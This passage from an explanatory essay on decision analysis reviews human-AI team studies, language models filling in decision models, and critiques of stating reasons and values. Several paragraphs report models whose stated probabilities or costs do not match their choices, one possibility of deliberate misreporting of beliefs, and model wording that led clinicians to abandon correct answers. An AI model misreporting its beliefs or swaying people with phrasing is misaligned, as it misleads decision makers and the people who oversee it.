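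Miller recognised that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that examining several options takes more effort than considering one recommendation. He intended the approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider. Removing the recommendation may also change the evidence that a language model produces. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, identified 17 roles for language models in human decisions and found, using clinical cases, that a model's role can influence its output.

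### Whether to combine them at all

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23. This second comparison varied with the task. The combination did worse by 0.27 when people chose between set options and better by 0.19 when they created something, though that gain was not clearly different from zero.

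The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. One study that Vaccaro and colleagues included used the same design for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The ideal weights point to another possible reason. When the machine is much better and has most of the same evidence, the person's opinion should count for little, so giving it even modest weight lowers accuracy.

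Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference in that analysis. For *AutoAnalysis*, an update on generative AI, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with significantly larger gains over people working alone.

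This does not necessarily mean that explanations now help people judge advice. The AI was usually better than the people on decision tasks, so explanations would also have produced a gain if they only persuaded people to agree with it more often. The comparison is also exploratory, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The finding that human-AI combinations perform worse than the better of the two alone is more reliable because it appears in two largely separate sets of studies, although only 171 of the 1,955 newer results included a score for the AI working alone.

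If people weigh a machine's advice badly, an organisation can divide the cases between them and the machine. In an earlier version of their radiology paper, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) concluded that, unless radiologists' mistakes in weighing advice can be corrected, it is best to send cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported that Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the paper, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol had called for a clear separation of roles. Someone must still identify the cases that the AI handles badly, but a hospital can use thousands of past records to do this, whereas a radiologist has to do it one image at a time.

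Another option is to pool the person's and the machine's answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that included both people and AI were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of errors. In terms of the earlier formula, their evidence overlapped little enough for both opinions to be useful, and no doctor had to decide how much weight to give the machine.

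### Legal conditions

US and EU laws both set conditions about people's ability to review a machine's advice. Under a 2016 amendment to the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, however well its output is explained. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, staying aware of automation bias and being able to override its output. This requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 or August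 2028, depending on the type of system. Participants in the apartment experiments overlooked how the extra bathrooms affected the price, even though they could review the basis for every price and override it.

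## Language models as builders and users of decision models

Pathfinder needed 13,736 probabilities from one expert. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, could supply that many in an afternoon for about ten dollars. It can also suggest alternatives and draw the arrows of an influence diagram. If its answers are good, this would remove much of the labour that has kept decision analysis slow.

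Language models also give advice without a decision model, and they will add a probability on request. A person who reads both will naturally assume that the advice was based on the probability. In 2026, several research groups tested whether it was.

### A Bayesian network filled in by simulated customers

Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, used a language model to fill in a Bayesian network, which is an influence diagram without decisions or utilities. They wanted to advise a provider of Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine, on how to attract people with diabetes. The network has eight variables and 99 independent probabilities.

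1. Rahul and Chowdhury drew the arrows themselves, using theories of health behaviour. A customer's health and the barriers they see to Ayurvedic and to Western treatment affect their attitude to Ayurveda. Attitude, health consciousness, confidence in following the treatment and social pressure then affect whether they intend to see an Ayurvedic doctor.
2. They gave each variable two or three levels, such as "low" and "high", and described each level in words.
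3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash invented 100 customers, including a 32-year-old software engineer from Bengaluru and a 48-year-old housewife from Uttar Pradesh.
4. For each customer and each combination of circumstances, a program asked Gemini for the probabilities from that customer's point of view. Intention alone has 54 combinations.
5. For each table entry, the program discarded the highest and lowest tenth of the answers and averaged the rest.
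6. The program drew 100,000 imaginary people from the finished network and re-estimated the tables from them.

The survey took 8,601 calls to Gemini and two hours, and cost about $6. The last step adds no information, because the imaginary people come from the same tables.

In the finished network, 53% of customers have a high intention to see an Ayurvedic doctor. Among customers with high confidence the figure is 84%, but raising everybody's confidence would bring the total only to 54%, since confident customers' high intention comes mainly from their favourable attitude. Changing social norms would bring it to 61%, and doing both would bring it to about 68%. If these numbers are right, a provider who looked only at the correlation would spend money on raising confidence when changing social norms would increase intention more.

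Nobody compared them with real customers, as Rahul and Chowdhury acknowledged. They tested the network against 11 predictions from the theories and counted seven as confirmed. This is weak validation because the same theories had determined the network's arrows, and Gemini's training data very likely included them. Agreement may therefore show only that Gemini can reproduce textbook theory.

The published tables also contradict some of the reported results. They imply that 78% of customers who see high barriers to Ayurvedic treatment have a favourable attitude to it, compared with 17% of those who see low barriers. The theory predicts the opposite, yet Rahul and Chowdhury counted that prediction as confirmed. They rejected the prediction that a favourable attitude raises intention, although the tables give a high intention to about 90% of customers with a favourable attitude and to fewer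 than 30% of the others. All five verdicts involving attitude are the reverse of what the tables imply, so the labels "low" and "high" may have been swapped in the tests. The unexpected figures for barriers are a separate problem, since the campaign results follow from the tables as printed.

A reader can find these errors because the model is written down, but Rahul and Chowdhury reviewed the tables by hand and judged them plausible.

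People drew the graph in this project. Rahul and Chowdhury cite Babakov and colleagues (2024), who had several language models propose graphs and chose one by majority vote. Babakov and colleagues warned that the models might have memorised well-known example networks, which would make them look better at the task than they are.

### Estimating the parts before the whole

A language model can also work through a single decision in pieces. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method for this, using the example of a farmer choosing which fruit to plant. The farmer supplies a goal, a list of fruits and some background reports.

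1. The language model names the uncertain factors that matter, such as rainfall or prices, and a few possible values for each.
2. It rates every value in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A program turns the words into numbers and draws possible futures from them.
3. The language model ranks small batches of fruits paired with futures by how well they serve the farmer's goal. A statistical formula turns the rankings into utilities, much as chess ratings come from wins and losses.
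4. The program averages the utilities for each fruit and picks the highest.

In tests on farming and investment decisions with the models of the time, Liu and colleagues found accuracy at best 40% higher than with other ways of prompting. The structure also makes two weaknesses easy to see. First, the program treats the factors as independent, although a poor harvest, for example, usually raises prices. Second, ranking outcomes that are certain does not show what risks the farmer would take to get a better one, whereas a standard gamble measures this directly. The utilities are the language model's guess at the farmer's priorities.

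Marom (2026), in *UtilityMax Prompting*, put the whole calculation into the prompt. The prompt describes an influence diagram in which the language model's answer is the only decision. It tells the model to propose candidate answers, estimate each component for every candidate, combine the estimates with a given formula and return the best candidate. For recommending films to somebody who wants romantic comedies, the formula was

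score = expected rating × P(comedy) × P(romance)

Suppose one film has an expected rating of 4.5, a 0.9 probability of being a comedy and a 0.3 probability of being a romance. Multiplying these gives a score of 1.2. A film with an expected rating of 3.8 and a probability of 0.8 for each genre scores 2.4, so it ranks higher. With multiplication, a film has to satisfy every condition, whereas adding would let a high score on one make up for a low score on another.

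Marom tested this on 20 users of the film site MovieLens. Each model saw 100 of a user's past ratings and chose ten films from the next 50 the user had watched. A choice counted as correct if the film belonged to both genres and the user had rated it at least 4 out of 5.

| Correct films out of ten | Plain request | Strict request | UtilityMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
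| GPT-5.4 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The gain of about half a film was consistent across the three models. But the plain request said the user was in the mood for "comedy and romance movies", which could mean films of either kind, while the formula made clear that a film had to be both. A plain request for films that are both comedies and romances might have produced some of the same gain, but Marom did not test one.

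In DeLLMa, an ordinary program calculates the recommendation from the displayed numbers, so a user can rely on the recommendation to follow from them. UtilityMax leaves the calculation to the language model, so the model's final answer may not agree with its estimates.

### Information that the stated probability leaves out

When a language model gives a probability and a recommendation, the two may be separate pieces of text. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a way to check that works without knowing the model's utilities. (One of them, Eric Horvitz, had helped to build Vista and Pathfinder.)

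1. They showed the model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease.
2. In a separate conversation, they showed it the same details and had it diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.
3. They tested whether the choice helped to predict who really had the disease, among patients for whom the model had stated the same probability.

If a model's stated probability of disease reflects all the information about the disease that affects its diagnosis, knowing the diagnosis as well doesn't help predict who is ill. Suppose a model states a probability of 30% for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, of whom 20 are ill, and not in the other 60, of whom 10 are ill. The risk is 50% in the first group and about 17% in the second, so the diagnoses reflect information in the records that the stated probability leaves out.

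Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed, though mostly by small amounts. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 at high effort and for DeepSeek-R1, 6% for GPT-5 at minimal effort and 15% for Llama. The average reduction was largest on the heart disease task, at 16%.

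They also checked whether a higher stated probability shifted choices towards actions that make more sense when the patient is ill. It clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the rule. A model that passed both tests would behave like a reasonable decision maker who held the stated belief. It could still be misreporting its belief on purpose, because the tests use only its answers.

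### Costs that the choices reveal

A recommendation also depends on utilities, and choices can reveal them, as with the engineer who stopped the burn. A doctor who acts only when the probability of a disease is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, behaves as if a missed case were four times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied this reasoning to the same models and medical tasks.

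They found the costs of a miss, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained each model's choices, given its stated probabilities. They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often each set of costs led to the choice the model made.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its choices | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
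| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because they are derived from the same choices used to test them. Even so, the stated costs did badly. The costs that GPT-5 stated at minimal effort matched fewer of its own choices than random guessing would, which is about a third with three options.

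The last column shows that GPT-5 at high effort can follow a consistent rule when given the probability. But giving the models a probability also changed the rule. They became less willing to defer, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. Supplying a better probability to correct a model's beliefs may therefore also change its apparent utilities.

Telling a model which costs to use only partly worked. The costs implied by its choices usually moved in the right direction, but often fell short of the target or overshot it. GPT-5 at high effort came close to the target more often than the other models, but its implied costs still moved the wrong way in one of eight settings. A doctor who types in a patient's priorities therefore cannot assume that the advice reflects them.

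### The same decision in different words

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. The models had to judge whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher average. Some questions described the same decision in three ways:

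- Act if the probability is above 33%.
- Missing the event is twice as costly as a false alarm.
- Acting is a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it does not.

The bet breaks even when 2p = 1 − p, or p = 1/3, so somebody who maximises expected points should act in the same cases each time. Smolin and Wilder estimated the probability at which each model switched. Weaker models switched at different points for different wordings, and often needed a higher probability to bet. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models, and GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the thresholds in its instructions.

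Smolin and Wilder also tested how well a single number could predict a model's answers to all the questions about a case. For the best models, one stated probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Yamin and colleagues had found that the stated probability leaves something out, but this result suggests that not much is missing in newer models.

The probability a model states can still change from one attempt to the next. When Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from the line of reasoning the model happened to take. A user who sees a single probability is therefore seeing only one of several the model could have given.

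Wording has a much larger effect on models that answer without reasoning. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six such models a choice between a safe option and a gamble, such as saving 200 of 600 people for certain or taking a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The other version described the same safe option as 400 people dying for certain. The share of safe choices fell by 27 to 79 percentage points when the wording changed from gains to losses. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time with the gain wording and 38% of the time with the loss wording.

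Reading more about the options narrowed the gap for some models. After choosing and reading four information cards, GPT-4.1 had a gap of only 4 points, while GPT-4o-mini's was still 66. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so they may have made the safe option more attractive without making the models less sensitive to wording. Several of these models are old, and Chandramouli and Gernand switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning. They cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues (2026) in which the reasoning models were not sensitive to this kind of wording.

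### Wrong beliefs and wrong use of beliefs

Bad advice can come from a wrong probability or from a failure to act on a right one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated these causes using problems with a known true probability and stated losses. They compared the expected loss of the action the model chose, the action its stated probability implied, and the best action.

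belief loss = cost of the implied action − cost of the best action

use loss = cost of the chosen action − cost of the implied action

All the costs use the true probability, and the two losses add up to the total. Suppose a false warning costs 3 and missing a hailstorm costs 7, so a forecaster should issue a warning when the probability of hail is above 0.3. If the true probability is 0.4, warning has an expected cost of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and not warning has an expected cost of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8.

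| Stated probability | Choice | Belief loss | Use loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No warning | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.40 | No warning | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | Warning | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

In the last row, the advice is right but the probability beside it is misleading, so a user who trusted the number and ignored the advice would do worse.

For their main test, Sun and colleagues gave the models rows of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. The models estimated the probability for a new case and, in separate conversations, chose an action under nine sets of costs. With at most one feature, GPT-5.5 (medium reasoning effort), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both high effort) made no costly mistakes. The next table gives the average losses with five features, as a percentage of the largest possible loss.

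| Model | Belief loss | Use loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high effort | 2.6 | −1.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 3.1 | 6.1 | 9.3 |

Reasoning barely improved GPT-5.5's beliefs here, but it removed most of the model's use loss. When Sun and colleagues gave the model the probability, it reliably chose the right action with reasoning and did so in 87% to 90% of cases without reasoning.

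Even the strongest models' belief loss may not reflect a mistake. Sun and colleagues generated outcomes that depended only on the number of features present, but did not tell the models this. A model that used only past cases with exactly the same features could reasonably arrive at a somewhat different answer. Scored against that answer, GPT-5.5 at medium effort had a total loss of about zero. The apparent error came from a different assumption about the structure of the problem, which an influence diagram would have shown as a different set of arrows.

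Sun and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with different rewards. On a hail-forecasting task, rewarding accurate probabilities cut the belief loss by 12.5 percentage points. The total loss fell by only 2.4 points when the model gave its probability and its choice in separate conversations, but by 11.1 points when it stated the probability first and could see it while choosing. Rewarding good decisions cut the total loss by 18.4 points but the belief loss by only 2 points. Developers who reward only good advice may therefore get a system that gives better advice but still states poor probabilities.

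### How phrasing can move a person

A language model can have a sound probability and still express it misleadingly. In decision-model terms, its wording might change a reader's probability for an outcome, or how bad the outcome seems. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, a study of 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. The participants answered questions from the US medical licensing examination, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answers.

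The analyses helped overall, raising accuracy over the 939 judgements from 45.7% to 57.5%. But participants also changed a right answer to a wrong one 2.81% of the time, on average across the models. The rate was zero with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.4% with GPT-5.1 and 6.6% with a version of Llama 3.1 8B.

Some participants blamed a particular phrase for their mistake. One had correctly reasoned that a patient with earwax and good hearing had no other problem, then switched after reading that the wax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues interpreted this as loss aversion, a tendency to give potential losses extra weight. But the sentence could equally have made hearing loss seem more likely, and the participant's explanation isn't enough to tell which effect caused the switch.

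The model's errors account for some of these changes. Participants who started with the right answer abandoned it 10.3% of the time when the model's answer was wrong. They also abandoned it 5.6% of the time when the model's answer was right, and they could not have done so by copying that answer. The most common theme in the explanations was deference to the AI as an expert source, which is closer to automation bias than to an effect of wording.

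Cheng and colleagues had the models express the same set of facts to isolate the effect of wording. They then used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to simulate a rational reader and a biased one. The two simulated readers gave different answers to 1.1% of questions with GPT-5.1's wording and 14.6% with Llama 3.1 8B's. For the larger models, the rational reader was hardly more accurate than the biased one. No people took part in this test, and simulated readers can be a poor substitute, as Shu and colleagues found when they trained explanations. The study therefore shows that a model's analysis can lead people to abandon a right answer, but not how often phrasing alone does so.

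### Reading a displayed probability

Suppose a language model puts the probability of an infection at 25% and recommends treatment. The doctor can apply the coherence check to this output. At 25%, treatment makes sense only if leaving an infection untreated is more than three times as bad as treating a patient who does not have one. If the doctor thinks it is only twice as bad, the recommendation does not follow from the model's probability and the doctor's utilities.

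A mismatch may mean that the 25% estimate leaves out something in the record that affected the recommendation, or that the model weighed the outcomes differently. Asking the model how it weighed them is a poor way to find out, because the models described their own priorities badly. It is safer to have the model state the probability first, and then use an ordinary program to calculate the recommendation from that probability and the patient's utilities, as DeLLMa does in its last step. Asking for the probability several times, in different words, shows how stable the estimate is.

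With the strongest models, a doctor can reasonably treat the displayed probability as a good but incomplete summary of the belief behind the advice. With a weaker model, or one that answers without reasoning, the doctor should first test whether this holds on similar cases. With any model, the probability can be consistent with the advice and still be inaccurate, and the doctor can check its accuracy only against the records of earlier patients.

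## What can be lost when reasons and values must be stated

Requiring a language model to state a probability before it chooses can change its choice, sometimes for the better. The same requirement can change people's choices, and critics of decision analysis argue that it often makes them worse. An expert may drop a good reason because it is hard to put into words, or a company may avoid analysing a danger because a jury could later punish the company for writing the analysis down.

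### Experts who do not compare options

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues asked experienced fire commanders how they had chosen between courses of action at recent fires. The commanders said they had recognised what kind of fire it was and had usually known at once what to do. They insisted that they had not been "making choices" or "assessing probabilities".

*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) describes recognition-primed decisions, in which recognising a situation tells an expert which goals are realistic, which signs to watch, what should happen next and how people normally respond. If there is time, the expert imagines carrying out the usual response. If it would go wrong, they change it or move on to the next most typical one. They take the first action that should work, without scoring it against the others.

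One commander found a fire in the laundry chute of a four-storey apartment building. He saw no smoke at the front, so he judged that the fire had just started and sent crews with hoses to the first and second floors to get above it. They reported that the fire had already passed them. When he saw smoke coming from under the roof, he realised that the whole building was at risk and switched to search and rescue. The crews got everyone out, but the fire gutted the building.

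If experts work this way, a table of alternatives misdescribes their skill. The commander's important judgement was what kind of fire he faced. If an analyst had asked him for the probability of each outcome, he might have given numbers he had not used to decide. The table below shows how often people in five studies decided difficult cases by recognition.

| Decision makers | Decisions studied | Made by recognition |
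|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders | 156 | 80% |
| City fire commanders, second study: experts | 48 | 58% |
| City fire commanders, second study: novices | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The researchers counted a decision as analytical if there was any sign that the person had compared two options, so these figures may understate how often people relied on recognition. However, the 80% includes trivial decisions, and much of the evidence comes from people's own accounts of their thinking. The table also shows only how common recognition is, and a common method can still fail badly.

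In Klein's own example, a Libyan airliner strayed over the Sinai in 1973, seemed to prepare to land, and then turned away to the west. An Israeli general tried to imagine an innocent pilot doing this, could not, and decided to force the plane down. It was a passenger flight that had lost its way, and 108 people died. Klein wrote that even in retrospect it was hard to name a better strategy, but a decision analyst could suggest comparing the harms of the two possible mistakes. If bringing down an innocent plane is ten times as bad as letting a hostile one escape, the general should act only if the probability that the plane is hostile is above 10/11, or 91%. His failure to think of an innocent explanation hardly justifies that much confidence.

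Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for studying errors of judgement, to settle when intuition deserves trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and that the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Fire commanders meet them fairly well, because they soon see whether they have misread a fire. A clinician who reads personality questionnaires may never learn which diagnoses were wrong, and the general must have had little practice with lost airliners.

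Klein and colleagues accept that analysis suits some decisions. People turn to it when the data are abstract numbers, when there are many combinations to consider, when different parties disagree, or when they have to justify the choice. A Shuttle engine burn fits much of that description, and analysts can build the model long before the emergency. A fire commander would get more from a critiquing system that intervened only when something looked wrong.

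### Worse choices after giving reasons

Explaining a preference may also damage it. In the first experiment in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated strawberry jams, some of them after analysing why they liked or disliked each one. The ratings of students who did not analyse their reasons had a correlation of 0.55 with those of expert tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who did.

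In the second experiment, which is closer to decision analysis, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course, much as an analyst asks people to score options. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggested that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, and that rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike.

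Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* that disagreeing with experts about jam is not obviously a mistake, so they tested whether people would regret their own choices. Forty-three women looked at five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Everyone then chose one to take home. Of those who had not given reasons, 95% chose a painting, compared with 64% of those who had.

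When an experimenter telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had given reasons were, on average, less satisfied with their posters, although they had liked them just as much as the other women did when they chose them. It is easier to say why a cat on a rope is funny than why a Monet is beautiful, and Wilson and colleagues think that people giving reasons focus on whatever is easy to say about a picture and that their usual taste later returns.

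These experiments are small. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out that most participants in the jam study tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have been relying on fading memories when they gave their reasons. In an early version, five people wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that is too few people to settle the matter.

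Later results are mixed. In *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009) had people give reasons before rating options and found no significant difference. *The effect of introspection on judgment and decision making* (2016) reports that when people chose between images, the effect of explaining depended on how good their explanations were.

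The bolder claim that people choose better when they are distracted from thinking at all has held up less well. In one early study, 60% of distracted participants picked the best of four imaginary cars, compared with 25% of those who deliberated. But according to the MIT Press Reader, a later experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage for distraction under any condition tested.

People also seem to know more about their own choices than the jam study suggests. Participants in *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* were often highly accurate about how they had chosen, and more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Knowledge of the subject also helps. In an earlier experiment by Wilson and others, giving reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of those who knew a lot.

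The danger is therefore greatest when someone has to put an unfamiliar feeling into words. A patient asked to rate life after a stroke may have to do this, especially if the patient forms the preference during the interview. The list of attributes can increase the danger. Leisti, Vaahteranoksa and colleagues (2022), in *The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!*, warn that asking people to judge a product on predefined attributes may divert them from the ones they would normally care about. An analyst can guard against this by recording the patient's overall preference before asking about individual attributes, and by repeating the questions a few weeks later.

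### Reasons that outsiders can follow

In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that requiring experts to give the public their reasons can change the work itself. Understanding those reasons often takes training, so an expert who must satisfy outsiders may invent reasons they will accept, a danger the philosopher Onora O'Neill had already pointed out. Nguyen's greater worry is that the expert may act only in ways that outsiders will find easy to understand.

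Suppose an experienced nurse senses that a baby is getting worse although every reading is normal. If the hospital requires a number to justify calling a doctor, she may wait until a reading becomes abnormal. She would then give an honest reason for the call, but make it later than she would have without the requirement.

Nguyen makes a similar argument about communities. People with a shared history may understand why something matters to them without being able to explain it to anyone else. If they have to defend their choices to outsiders, they may stop acting on that understanding. He accepts that transparency exposes corruption and bias, but concludes that it also does harm.

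There is some evidence for the pressure he describes. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, participants preferred people who deliberated to those who relied on intuition, even when both had scored 95% on a reasoning test. An expert who wants others' approval therefore has a motive to look analytical, whether or not analysis helps.

The US Federal Reserve offers a test with real experts. In 1993 the committee that sets interest rates agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings with a five-year delay. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the discussions before and after this change in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018). After the change, newer members, who had the most to gain from a good reputation, brought more data to the meetings but also conformed more in the debate over policy. The conformity supports Nguyen, but on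 the researchers' measure of influence, the benefit from better preparation outweighed it.

Experts can also state their reasons to other experts rather than to the public. Pathfinder's specialists, for example, had to agree among themselves on what they meant by a "rare" cell. Experts may also have less insight that they can't put into words than they believe. Goldberg's clinicians noticed some things that a weighted sum of the test scores missed, but they gained less accuracy from this than they lost through inconsistency. A hospital with good records could let the nurse call whenever she is worried and check later how often she was right, without asking her to explain each call.

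### Blame for putting a price on safety

Writing down values can be more dangerous than writing down reasons. In 1973 Ford sent US regulators an analysis of a proposed rule to reduce fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. The change would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. It would prevent 180 deaths, which Ford valued at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each, and the loss of 2,100 vehicles at $700 each. These benefits totaled about $49.5 million, so Ford concluded that the rule was not worthwhile.

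The document became notorious in 1977, when a magazine published it in an exposé of the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. The calculation covered a different kind of accident, in cars and light trucks throughout the American industry, and its $200,000 was based on the regulators' own figure. Many people still mistakenly believe that Ford used it to decide against fixing the Pinto.

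The economist and legal scholar W. Kip Viscusi tested how juries might respond to such calculations in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service short descriptions of a car maker that had not made a safety improvement. They tended to award larger punitive damages if the company had weighed the cost of the improvement against the lives at stake. Damages also tended to be larger when the company had placed a higher value on each life, perhaps because participants anchored on the figure. A company that valued lives more highly, and would therefore install more safety features, could expect a harsher penalty. Real jurors hear lawyers for both sides and deliberate together, so the effect in court may be different.

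Research on taboo trade-offs helps explain this reaction. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues (*The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, 2000), participants judged a hospital administrator who could pay for a boy's liver transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They thought less of an administrator who saved the boy after long thought than of one who saved him at once. When the choice was between the lives of two boys, long thought improved their opinion of the administrator. People seem to object to weighing a life against money, even when the decision is to save the life. Asking for reasons may not soften this objection, since people who thought about their reasons were more sensitive to moral norms when judging moral dilemmas (*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*).

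A company that expects this reaction has a motive not to analyse the danger, or not to keep a record. But it still has to make the trade-off. On Ford's other figures, the rule was worthwhile if preventing a death was worth more than about $690,000. Any company that rejected the change on those figures would be acting as if a life were worth less than that, even if no one had done the sum. Because Ford wrote its numbers down, a critic can calculate that threshold and argue that $200,000 was far too low.

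Analysts can also describe money in terms of what else it would buy. If the transplant would mean closing a ward, the administrator is choosing between patients, and people are more willing to accept careful thought about that choice. This description is honest only if the money would otherwise keep the ward open. It also does not answer the objection that Ford was weighing its customers' lives against costs to the industry. Ford's customers had no say in the risks they faced, unlike the crew in the engine-burn example, who put numbers on risks to their own mission.

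### Criteria that people learn to satisfy

People can respond to a published rule, so a measure that determines rewards may stop measuring what it used to. England's ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described a suspicious cluster of reported times just under eight minutes, and evidence that about a third of the services had "corrected" their times.

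The formula of grades and test scores that Dawes used for graduate students would face the same problem if a university published its weights. Applicants could take easier courses and pay for test coaching, whereas the students in Dawes's data had not chosen their courses with the formula in mind.

Keeping the weights secret would slow gaming, but applicants would also lose the chance to find errors. Designers can sometimes choose weights that make gaming less attractive. Suppose an hour of coaching adds 4 points to a student's test score, while an hour of real study adds 2 points to the test score and 3 to the grades. If only the test counts, coaching is the better use of time. If the two count equally, study adds 5 points in total and coaching adds 4. Study is the better choice whenever the weight on grades is more than two-thirds of the weight on the test.

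Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019) that, in their model, if any reasonable scoring rule can induce people to make the kind of effort the designer wants, a simple weighted sum can too. Sometimes no rule can, because cheating improves every available measure with less effort than real work does. Falsified ambulance times are an example, and the remedy is an independent clock.

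### A model covers only what its builders thought of

Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) provided much of the theory behind expected utility, acknowledged its limits. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can add it to the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Savage called such a simplified description of a decision a "small world". In principle, a decision maker should consider everything that could ever follow from each act, but he thought people could not plan even a picnic that way.

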